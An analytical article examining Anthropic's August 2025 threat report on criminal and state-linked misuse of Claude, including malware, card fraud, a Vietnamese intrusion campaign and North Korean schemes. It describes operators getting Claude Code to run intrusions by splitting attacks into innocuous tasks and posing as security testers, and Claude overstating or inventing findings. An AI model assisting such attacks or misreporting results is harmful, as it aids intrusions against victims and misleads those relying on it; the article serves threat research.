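# Fraud and state-linked misuse of Claude in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report

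## The August 2025 report and how its shorter cases were found

The American AI developer Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) on 27 August 2025. The report describes ten cases in which criminals and state-linked groups misused Claude, the company's family of AI language models. People reach Claude through a chat app, a programming interface that lets other software send it requests, or coding tools, mainly Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent that takes instructions in plain language, then writes code and runs it on the user's computer. A criminal can therefore use it to search a network for weak passwords, instead of just asking a chat model how to do so.

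Throughout the report, "threat actor" means a person or group carrying out harmful activity online, whether or not anyone knows who they are, and "attribution" means the judgement of who is behind an operation. Analysts usually state how confident they are in an attribution. In the ten cases, attributions range from very vague (a "Spanish-speaking actor") to fairly specific (a North Korean campaign that outside researchers already tracked under several names).

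Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein wrote the report, which presents the work of Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team detects and investigates suspicious activity, attributes it where the evidence allows, bans accounts, improves safeguards and shares its findings with others. Anthropic said it published the report to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their own defences.

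Anthropic also claimed that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of any company. The cases offer little direct evidence for this, because Anthropic sees only the traffic to its own models. The most direct evidence is a romance scam bot that offered its users several AI models, including Claude. The claim is still plausible, since little of what the actors asked for seems specific to Claude.

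### Three long cases and seven short ones

Three cases fill fourteen of the report's twenty-five pages. In the first, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded payment, sometimes more than $500,000, to keep it private. In another, a seller based in Britain used Claude to build ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write the difficult parts alone. In the third, North Koreans relied on Claude to win and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies.

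These three long cases got nearly all the attention. In the announcement that accompanied the report, Anthropic summarised each of them and gave the remaining cases a single sentence. That sentence mentions "the use of multiple AI agents to commit fraud", which matches none of the four fraud cases exactly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, also covers only the three long cases in its entry for the report, *Incident 1201*.

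The other seven get about a page each.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | Action stated in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese operator targeting Vietnamese infrastructure | Ad hoc threat hunting | Extra monitoring; intelligence shared with authorities |
| North Korean malware campaign | Automated checks on new accounts | Two of four accounts banned |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, an analysis tool | None |
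| Analysis of data stolen by malware | Not given | None |
| Store for stolen payment cards | Not given | None |
| Telegram bot for romance scams | Lead from an independent researcher | None |
| Service supplying synthetic (made-up) identities | Not given | None |

### From threat hunting to an outside tip

In threat hunting, an investigator starts from a suspicion or a known pattern of abuse and searches for it manually, without an automated alert. Anthropic found both the extortionist and the operator in the Vietnamese case this way, and the term "ad hoc" suggests that no standing system was in place to detect them. The Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months, so the ordinary filters probably let much of it through. Anthropic says it has since built new detection systems for such activity. Its first report of this kind, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), described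 the intelligence programme as a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection misses, and the Vietnamese case fits that description.

The actors behind the North Korean malware campaign never sent Claude a prompt. On 22 October 2024 someone opened four accounts. Anthropic's automated system banned two of them immediately, and the owner abandoned the others. The actors had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic does not say what triggered the bans, but the system had no conversations to examine, so it must have judged the accounts by traces of this sort. Such a check is quick and takes few resources, but it depends on the intruder reusing infrastructure that someone has already exposed.

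A lead from an independent researcher first pointed Anthropic to the romance scam bot, a service on the messaging app Telegram. Anyone looking on Telegram could see the bot's marketing, whereas Anthropic's own servers would have received only requests for well-written messages.

The August 2025 report does not explain how Anthropic learned of the stolen-data, card-store and identity cases. An investigator may have started from the Russian-speaking hacking forum where the actor in the stolen-data case had shown off the work, but that is a guess. Claude's safeguards are therefore harder to judge, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's systems or someone else first detected the misuse in three of the four fraud cases.

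### How Clio finds patterns

The remaining route is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented as a way for Anthropic to learn what people do with Claude without staff reading their conversations. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could review, and many contain private information.

Clio first has a model read each conversation and note a few attributes, such as the user's task, while leaving out personal details. A second model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for notes with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups notes with similar embeddings. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and work down to a narrow one such as formulaic text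 for search engines.

In ordinary use, Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

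For safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff see the output, and designated reviewers read the flagged conversations when a group looks suspicious. Anthropic calls Clio an "automated privacy-preserving analysis tool" in the August report, which describes the ordinary mode better than the one used for safety work. People also make the final decision, since Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a Clio group alone.

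The method works best against coordinated abuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. They also warn that Clio is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, which makes it a slightly odd tool for finding one malware developer. Anthropic has not published the details, but the most likely explanation is that the developer returned to the same project repeatedly, producing enough similar conversations to form a group, and that without the size threshold even a small group was kept.

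Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and found that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed on a local copy of the system that it can leak private details from a user's chat despite its layers of privacy protection.

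### The Russian-speaking malware developer

The developer found through Clio worked in Russian and English and used Claude through the chat app, the API and Claude Code. With Claude's help, they built malware that could take screenshots, send out stolen data, receive commands through Telegram bots and detect when an analyst was examining it. They disguised it as ordinary software, including Zoom and cryptocurrency trading tools.

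Anthropic files this case under "no-code malware", a strange label given that, by Anthropic's own account, the developer understood assembly programming and Windows internals. The developer relied heavily on Claude to write the code but seems to have known what to ask for. The case differs from the ransomware seller's and only weakly supports the report's headline claim that AI lets people with few technical skills do what once took years of training.

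Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have dozens of antivirus programs scan a suspicious file, within two hours of Claude writing the code. They were submitted from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic describes this as a sign of "potential active deployment", and the caution is right. A victim or a company's security team might have uploaded the files, but so might the developer, to see which scanners caught them. Two hours is very fast for a victim to download a fake application, grow suspicious and submit it, which suggests the developer. Submissions from three countries make that less likely, though a person can easily disguise their location. Anthropic published no file fingerprints, so outsiders cannot look the samples up. Even so, the uploads show that someone turned Claude's code into a working file, which is more than several of the other short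 cases establish.

### What a provider's own cases can show

The evidence for all ten cases comes largely from records that only Anthropic holds. The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* ranks AI companies' logs as the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI, because a provider can see exactly what an attacker requested. Investigators who arrive after a break-in have to infer AI's role from what the intruder left behind. In *Threat report*, a reporter for the German technology site heise credited Anthropic with describing real events where other AI companies stay vague, and wondered whether its competitors would be as open.

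The same essay describes the weaknesses. Provider logs don't cover anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machine, and they show only part of what an attacker does when the work is split between several companies' models. Providers share findings only when it suits them. Anthropic has an interest in looking vigilant, and perhaps in having its models look powerful, and outsiders can't check the cases it left out.

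Anthropic has been open elsewhere about how it selects cases. It chose those in its first report because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, and in September 2026 it wrote that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Cases picked this way can prove that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or whether it is growing.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over a year. Of these, 560 had used AI to develop malware, so the Russian-speaking developer's activity was very common among them. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and because it covered only breaches of the cyber rules, it has no comparable figures for fraud.

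Outcomes are even harder for Anthropic to see. The report names no victims in the seven short cases and often describes harm tentatively, as when it says the Chinese operator "appears to have compromised" Vietnamese systems. Much of the illustrative material in the long cases, including prompts and ransom notes, was simulated by Anthropic's staff after their investigation. The short cases include less of this material, chiefly two screenshots, one from the forum where the stolen-data actor posted and one of the romance bot in use. The report also shows signs of hurried editing. A sentence about the Russian-speaking developer refining "evasion techniques" reappears word for word in the stolen-data case, where it makes little sense, and the page on the identity service repeats the text about the card store.

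Anthropic reports bans in all three long cases. Among the short ones, it reports a ban only for the North Korean malware campaign. For the Vietnamese case it mentions monitoring and sharing intelligence, and for the other five it states no action. It may well have banned those users too, as it said it had in every case in its first report.

### What Anthropic added in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) narrowed some of these gaps a year later. It explains that "GTG" in the company's numbered labels for the actors it tracks stands for Generative Threat Group. In August 2025, two of the long cases had these labels without explanation. None of the short cases had one, which makes them harder to connect with later activity.

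The newer report also lists indicators of compromise for many of its cases. These are domains, network addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. After Anthropic described a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, critics quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the company had focused on what AI could do for intruders and given defenders too little to work with. Most of the short cases in the August report also give defenders too little information.

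Finally, Anthropic defined "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. It judges uplift by whether the actor worked faster (speed), reached more targets (scale) or got further into them (depth). This requires estimating what the same person would have managed alone, which nobody observed. In August 2025 Anthropic had often asserted the answer, writing for instance that the card store's features would typically need teams of skilled developers. The case of the Russian-speaking developer shows how difficult the comparison is. The two hours between Claude's code and the first upload suggest a gain in speed, but there is no count of victims to show scale, and a programmer who already knew Windows that well might eventually have reached the same depth without AI.

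## State-linked cases: Vietnamese infrastructure and North Korean accounts

The nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure is the most serious of the seven short cases, judging by its targets. Anthropic attributes it to a "sophisticated Chinese threat actor" who appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to collect intelligence. That fits the first two targets, since phone companies hold call records and governments hold records on their citizens. The agricultural systems are harder to explain, and Anthropic does not say why the actor targeted them.

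The actor used Claude as a technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote scanning and break-in tools, helped to improve password cracking, analysed scan results and helped to plan the next move inside a network. Anthropic calls Claude an "assistant" in this case and does not describe it running commands on Vietnamese systems, although it does describe Claude Code running commands for the extortionist. The actor knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well, so Claude probably saved them time, and there is little sign that the campaign would have been impossible without it.

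### Twelve of fourteen tactics

Anthropic measures the breadth of the campaign with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue sorts this behaviour into tactics, which are intruders' goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, Credential Access is the tactic of stealing account names and passwords, and one technique for it is trying common passwords until one works.

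In August 2025, the version of MITRE's ATT&CK framework for company and government networks had 14 tactics. MITRE listed them roughly in the order of an attack, from Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) to Impact (disrupting or destroying its systems). Intruders can skip some tactics and return to others.

Anthropic says the actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 MITRE ATT&CK tactics but does not name the 12. The six listed activities can be roughly matched to tactics using MITRE's definitions.

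| Activity | Closest tactic | Arguably also |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tools to scan Vietnamese internet addresses | Reconnaissance | Resource Development |
| Building tools to attack websites, including WordPress sites | Initial Access | Resource Development |
| Improving the guessing and cracking of passwords | Credential Access | |
| Exploiting flaws in Linux to gain higher permissions | Privilege Escalation | |
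| Routing traffic through chains of other computers | Command and Control | Defense Evasion |
| Analysing scan results and planning moves between machines | Lateral Movement | Discovery |

The listed activities clearly cover six tactics, or nine on a generous reading, so at least three of the twelve that Anthropic counted have no listed activity behind them. The remaining tactics are Execution (running malicious code), Persistence (keeping a foothold), Collection (gathering data), Exfiltration (getting the data out) and Impact. Collection and Exfiltration matter most in an intelligence operation, but no listed activity shows Claude helping with either. Impact is probably one of the two tactics that Anthropic did not count, because spies rarely want to damage the systems they are watching. If so, Claude must have helped with Collection, Exfiltration or both, but Anthropic does not describe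 how.

The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude contributed. A tactic counts once, whether the actor asked one question about it or relied on Claude for it every day. An actor who asked a single question about each of twelve tactics would score 12, while one who had Claude scan a hundred networks, break into them, gather their data and copy it out might score only four.

Anthropic later had the same problem with techniques. In June 2026, it gave the Chinese espionage campaign of November 2025 its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. They stood out because they had an AI agent orchestrate the attack.

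The catalogue had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking security tools), making 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The October 2026 release still has 15. The figure of 12 of 14 uses the older list, so it isn't directly comparable with newer counts. Under the current list, the same campaign would cover 12 or 13 of 15.

### Break-in or attempt

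Anthropic described the outcome in two different ways on the same day. In the report, it wrote that the actor "appears to have compromised" all three kinds of target. In the accompanying announcement, it mentioned only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". This may just be loose wording, since the announcement covers the case in half a sentence, but a failed attempt is very different from a successful theft of government records.

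Some of the actor's requests suggest that it succeeded in breaking in, because people seldom need to plan their movement through a network until they are inside it. But an intruder can also prepare these steps in advance or practise them on a private test system.

Claude's reports of success would not be conclusive either. Anthropic's full account of the November case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes Claude claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic said it had validated a handful of intrusions in that campaign and notified affected organisations, but for the Vietnamese case it mentions only sharing intelligence with "relevant authorities".

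Anthropic makes the attribution because the actor wrote mainly in Chinese, asked Claude to do the same, used methods resembling those of Chinese groups, and chose targets that matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not state a level of confidence or name a group.

The language is weak evidence of a state link, since many people who write Chinese have no connection to the Chinese state. Anthropic doesn't describe the methods it recognised, so nobody else can assess them. The targets are the best evidence. Criminals also trade telecommunications and government records, but Anthropic reports no sale or ransom demand in nine months. It calls the actor's characteristics "consistent with Chinese APT operations" but doesn't say that the Chinese state ordered the campaign. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long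 period, usually for a government.

China had a motive to hack Vietnam. Nguyen (2025), in *Cybersecurity Profile 2025*, links Chinese hacking of Vietnam to the South China Sea dispute and reports that Vietnam publicly named five hacking groups in 2023, including APT31, APT41 and Mustang Panda. Telecommunications companies were also a common target. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 25-09* (2025) reports that on 27 August 2025, the day Anthropic's report came out, 13 countries warned about China-linked spying on telecommunications and government networks. Their warning singled out a group called Salt Typhoon, which Anthropic does not mention.

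All this makes the Vietnamese case plausible but does not confirm it. No Vietnamese agency or phone company appears to have responded in public, nor does any outside investigator appear to have found traces of the campaign. Nguyen's profile came out two months after Anthropic's report and does not mention it. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) relies on Anthropic's word for the claim and notes that China has repeatedly criticised such accusations. The lack of public confirmation proves little, because victims often keep break-ins quiet and Anthropic published no technical traces that would let others look for the campaign.

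### North Korean accounts and remote workers

The owner of the four North Korean accounts from October 2024 lost or abandoned them before sending Claude a prompt. Anthropic links the accounts to Contagious Interview, a campaign whose operators offer software developers fake jobs and send them coding tests that contain hidden malware. Other researchers track the group as Famous Chollima, DEV#POPPER or UNC5342.

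Anthropic had no prompts to read, so it had to infer the accounts' purpose from the campaign's other activity. It suggests that the actors may have wanted to improve their malware, write convincing coding tests, approach victims on LinkedIn and GitHub, run fake interviews or hide malware in code packages that programmers download. Those are reasonable guesses, but the actors might equally have wanted help with translation or ordinary programming. The list also seems to be partly based on hindsight, because it includes improving OtterCookie, which Anthropic elsewhere describes as malware that the campaign has developed since the bans.

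According to Anthropic, the bans "potentially prevented" the group from using Claude to improve its campaign. The campaign continued with new malware and ClickFix, a trick that persuades victims to run a harmful command themselves, and outside researchers counted more than 140 victims. The actors may have switched to another company's model, returned to Claude from unreported addresses, or worked without AI. The case is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's checks on new accounts can work, but no evidence of what AI adds to a malware campaign.

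The North Koreans in the remote-job scheme, by contrast, used Claude heavily, starting with inventing their professional backgrounds. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn the regime hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By Anthropic's count, 61% of the workers' activity was frontend development (what users see of a website or app), 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers and other backend systems. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, so Claude seems to have mattered more for keeping a job than for getting one.

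Anthropic goes further and claims that AI replaced years of training. North Korea used to prepare these workers at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out, and Anthropic says in its announcement that AI "has eliminated this constraint". The main evidence is how basic the workers' questions were. Examples simulated by Anthropic's staff include how to check whether a programming language is installed and what an emoticon means. Somebody who needs that much help would probably struggle to do the job alone. But the usage shares don't establish this, because competent developers also give frontend work to AI, and a worker holding several jobs at once would have good reason to. Anthropic provides no figures on how long these workers had trained, and the scheme began before language models were in wide use. AI may well have lowered the skill required, but the claim that it eliminated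 the training constraint is too strong.

### Later Chinese campaigns

In mid-September 2025, about three weeks after the August report, Anthropic detected a campaign in which Claude carried out far more of the operation than in the cases described in that report. Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

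The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Several copies of Claude carried out these tasks, mostly with standard security tools that they reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People stepped in mainly to approve the start of a break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

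Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Unlike the 12-of-14 figure, this is an estimate of how much the AI contributed, but Anthropic does not show the calculation, and humans still made the most important decisions. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check Claude's results because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, where it describes the actor more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

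In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) calls the operation "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". He contrasts it with SilkParasite, a group that targets Central Asian governments and that the security firm Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite seems to work quietly and use AI to develop more malware, based partly on leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys in its code. The Vietnamese campaign looks more like SilkParasite's, with skilled people using AI to build and improve their tools.

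The September 2026 report describes a group that both built tools and ran automated attacks. Anthropic tracks it as GTG-10007 and places its Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, Hunan. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations with "agent swarms", in which a lead agent splits a job among many others working in parallel. It saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions so the agents could resume a campaign. Other agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including from US military websites.

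Anthropic calls this espionage but does not call the group state-sponsored. The group collected military material, which fits a state's priorities, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. But Anthropic says the operators aimed their hands-on hacking exclusively at victims inside China, which is odd for Chinese state spies. They may have been practising, working for a contractor or looking for something to sell. This case seems to weaken the Vietnamese attribution slightly, because these operators also wrote Chinese, had real skills and pursued foreign governments, yet at least two of them were students.

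Evidence of similar operations has also come from outside Anthropic. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security firm Hunt.io found an open folder of 2,431 files on a server in Hong Kong, including victims' source code, attack scripts and operators' notes in Chinese. The operators had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate attacks that breached government systems.

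Hunt.io described another campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*. Nothing connects it to the one Anthropic reported in 2025. The operator divided the work among Claude and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the targets included industrial computers in Da Nang, Vietnam. The most extensive break-in hit a district government in Beijing, so this operator, like the Changsha group, attacked both Chinese and foreign targets.

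## Stolen data, stolen cards and false identities

Based on the four fraud cases in its August 2025 report, Anthropic claims that criminals' use of AI is "creating an end-to-end fraud supply chain", from analysing stolen data to making money from it. A fraud supply chain is the set of separate services that fraud depends on, such as stolen data, false identities, contact with victims and payment. Few fraudsters do all of this themselves. They buy what they lack, so an improvement in one service can help everyone who buys it.

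Anthropic lists four implications. AI turns stolen data into information about whom to target. It lets criminals quickly build infrastructure, such as online shops. It makes their operations more resilient, because they can adapt when they are detected or blocked. It lowers the barriers to technically sophisticated work, such as evading detection.

The cases come from different parts of the fraud business, but Anthropic reports no data, customers or money passing between them. One actor posted on a Russian-speaking forum, another spoke Spanish, and the romance scam bot (the fourth case) communicated mostly in Chinese. None of the cases covers money laundering, which is how most fraud ends. So "end-to-end" seems to mean that Anthropic found separate examples at several stages, a much weaker claim than the phrase suggests.

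### Profiling the victims of malware

A stealer log is the bundle of passwords, browser data and system details that malware copies from one infected computer. Criminals trade this kind of data in bulk. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues note in *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) that Genesis Market, a criminal site that authorities seized in 2023, had traded about 1.5 million compromised identities. Nobody can read that much data by hand, so buyers need a way to pick out the people worth pursuing.

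The actor in Anthropic's case gave Claude access to stealer logs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With MCP, a small program provides the model with a list of actions it can request, such as opening a file. When the model requests a file, the program returns its contents, so the user doesn't have to paste each log into a chat.

The inputs included two files common in stealer logs, UserInformation.txt and DomainDetects.txt. Their names suggest that the first describes the computer and its user, and the second lists websites found in the browser data. With Claude's help, the actor built a behavioural profile of each victim by sorting the sites into categories such as "SOCIALINK", "DARK" and "GAME", tracking how often the victim visited each site and ranking the victim's interests. The actor also searched the browsing patterns for security weaknesses.

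A simple script can count visits and sort well-known sites using a list. A language model is more useful for sorting unfamiliar sites and turning scattered details into a readable profile. Such a profile could help a criminal write a convincing message to the victim or guess which accounts are valuable, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone using such a profile in an attack. It calls the analysis automated and "at scale" but doesn't say how many logs the actor processed. The public evidence is a screenshot of the actor showing off the work on the forum xss.is, where people have good reason to exaggerate.

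The caption to that screenshot refers to "potential victims of stealer malware", and Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* likewise describes the actor as looking for potential targets. Both descriptions are confusing, because a stealer log exists only once malware has infected someone's computer. The people in the logs were already victims, though it is unclear what happened to them next.

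Anthropic had described a similar case in its first report, in March 2025. A skilled developer wanted to break into security cameras using leaked usernames and passwords. Claude helped to rewrite the developer's scraping toolkit and to build systems that processed posts from Telegram groups where criminals share stealer logs. The developer also collected information on internet-connected targets to try the passwords on. Anthropic banned the account but could not confirm that any of this worked. Claude mostly helped to write software to handle stolen data in that case, whereas in the August case it seems to have read the stolen data itself.

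The best evidence that AI helps criminals exploit stolen data comes from the report's first case, which involves extortion rather than fraud. The extortionist had Claude analyse victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and Anthropic reports ransom notes containing exact figures from those records. This evidence is the strongest because the case has real victims and shows how the criminal used the analysis.

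### Testing stolen cards

The second fraud case concerns carding, the trading and use of stolen payment-card details. A Spanish-speaking actor used Claude Code to maintain and improve an invite-only website that checked and resold stolen cards.

Resellers test cards because stolen ones lose value quickly. Banks cancel a card once they or its owner notice something wrong, and a buyer who gets a cancelled card will want a refund or go elsewhere. Criminals use services called card checkers to find out which cards still work.

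The store checked stolen cards and sold those that passed, using a system that Claude Code helped to build. The system rotated between three checking services and switched automatically when one failed, so losing a single service did not stop the business. Anthropic also mentions "dynamic API discovery", which probably means that the store could find other services by itself. The store limited its request rate and processed cards in batches with deliberate delays, because a rapid burst of checks is an obvious sign of fraud.

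These features are useful to a criminal, but they are also ordinary web programming. Legitimate online shops switch between payment providers and limit their requests too. Anthropic's claim that they would typically take a team to build seems exaggerated, since one competent developer could build most of them. Even so, Claude may well have saved the actor weeks of work. Anthropic mentions "enterprise-grade" security measures without describing them, and it gives no figures for cards, customers or sales.

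This store tested and resold cards that someone had already stolen, although the report's executive summary lists "stealing credit card information" among the uses of AI in fraud. Security Management repeated the error by saying the website was designed to steal card details.

### One sentence about false identities

A synthetic identity is a false identity made from invented details, often mixed with real ones. For example, a fraudster might combine a real person's national identity number with an invented name and date of birth, open an account, repay small loans until a lender offers a large one, and then disappear. The fraud can go unnoticed for a long time because there is no real borrower to report an unfamiliar bill. A synthetic identity service sells such identities, or the means to make them, to other criminals.

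Anthropic says an actor "successfully launched an operational synthetic identity service" and used Claude for various parts of its infrastructure. Only that one-sentence summary is specific to the case. The rest of the page, including the techniques, impact and actor profile, repeats the card store's page word for word. It describes rotating between three card checkers and processing stolen cards in batches, and says the actor "operated a carding service".

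Someone probably pasted in the wrong text. Anthropic does not say that one person ran both businesses, though that is conceivable, and even then card checking would be an odd description of an identity service. Anthropic does not appear to have published a corrected version, and in March 2026 its announcement still linked to the report at the same address.

Other publications repeated the mistake. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025) said that the identity service "rotates between three card validation services". Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* did not mention the card checkers, but it said criminals had used Claude to create synthetic identities and concluded that "Fraud is no longer manual". Anthropic's sentence mentions only infrastructure, which could mean a website, a database or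 a payment system. However, Anthropic's executive summary also lists creating false identities as a use of AI. The false professional backgrounds of the North Korean remote workers are much better documented.

The duplicated text also weakens the supply-chain claim. Anthropic's points about infrastructure, resilience and evasion closely match the features of the card store. Those points are based mostly on that one store, because there are no details of the identity service.

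### A card shop and an account factory in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a better-documented card shop. Anthropic suspects that its operator, a French speaker known as frkoo, is an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it.

frkoo used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Working keys went straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. Together with stolen access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub, they provided the way into most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to frkoo.

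The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic does not think this was meant to trick victims, and it was apparently a joke or a brand. The shop sold card records with the cardholder's personal details, information about the card and an interactive map of victims' addresses. Customers used it through Telegram. The same platform let people search data from several French breaches, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account details. frkoo kept developing the shop with AI access stolen from an Anthropic customer, a company that did not know it was supplying the AI.

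This case comes much closer to a supply chain than anything in the August 2025 report, because one operator searched for passwords, broke into companies, stored stolen data and sold cards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the cards came from frkoo's own break-ins or how many the shop sold, but it published the web address and the name of the Telegram bot, which outsiders can check.

The same report describes two methods that a Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, used to get around identity checks. This actor had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data from one victim.

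One method was a "fraud account factory", in which bots signed up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The bots used home internet connections and altered browser profiles to look like different people. Paid services solved the CAPTCHAs, other software read the confirmation emails, and automated steps got the accounts through identity verification. The actor then kept the verified accounts for later use.

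In the other method, the actor sent victims to a copy of a company's identity-check page. The fake site passed everything on to the real one, so the victim completed a genuine check while the actor captured their documents and logged-in session. The actor could then use the victim's account from another computer. Because a real person passes the check, this method doesn't need a synthetic identity that can fool it.

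These methods show what AI-assisted identity fraud might look like in practice, which is missing from the August 2025 report. Anthropic still doesn't say how many accounts the factory produced or which steps Claude built or ran. Bots, puzzle-solving services and fake login pages all existed before language models.

### Has AI lowered the barriers?

Anthropic has made stronger claims over time about how much AI reduces the skill needed for cybercrime. In March 2025, it wrote that AI could speed up the development of less sophisticated actors, "potentially" letting them work at a level that once took more expertise. By August, it said AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. In September 2026, it wrote that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

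The fraud cases in this section are weak evidence for this. Anthropic credits the actor who profiled malware victims with "advanced data processing capabilities" and the card store's operator with "sophisticated technical capabilities", so neither is a good example of a beginner. However, Anthropic may have judged their skill partly from work that Claude did. It acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2026, writing that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation.

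Sundriyal and colleagues, who are independent researchers, looked for the effect on Dread, a criminal forum on the anonymous Tor network. The Hacker News reported that the British ransomware seller from the August report had also advertised there. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026, and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud. They then searched for 32 AI-related terms, including ChatGPT, Claude and deepfake.

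| Stage | What its communities discuss | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and card skimming | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake and forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

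AI came up in only 0.30% of all posts and comments, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. Mentions rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards, but the money-laundering community did not mention AI until February 2025, more than two years after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their findings "only partially" support the idea that AI lowers barriers for criminals.

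The findings only loosely fit Anthropic's claim that AI is used at every stage, since AI appears at all six stages but barely at some of them. They better fit the idea of a supply chain, because about 72% of users took part in only one stage, and just 89 of 50,761 were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier one. Someone like frkoo, who worked at several stages, would be unusual on Dread.

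Counting words measures how much people talk about AI, and a criminal can use Claude every day without mentioning it. An advertisement for a card shop built with Claude Code would be counted only if it mentioned AI. The overall percentage also includes nearly five years of posts from before ChatGPT existed. The low numbers are decent evidence that AI is not a major topic among these fraudsters, but much weaker evidence that few of them use it.

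*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines discussions on criminal forums and chat channels. From an archive of more than 100 million posts, the researchers selected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related terms and had started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, choosing some at random and some by topic, and using a language model to find the rest. The model was fairly good at finding relevant threads but almost always wrong about what they showed, including whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, so the researchers relied on their own reading.

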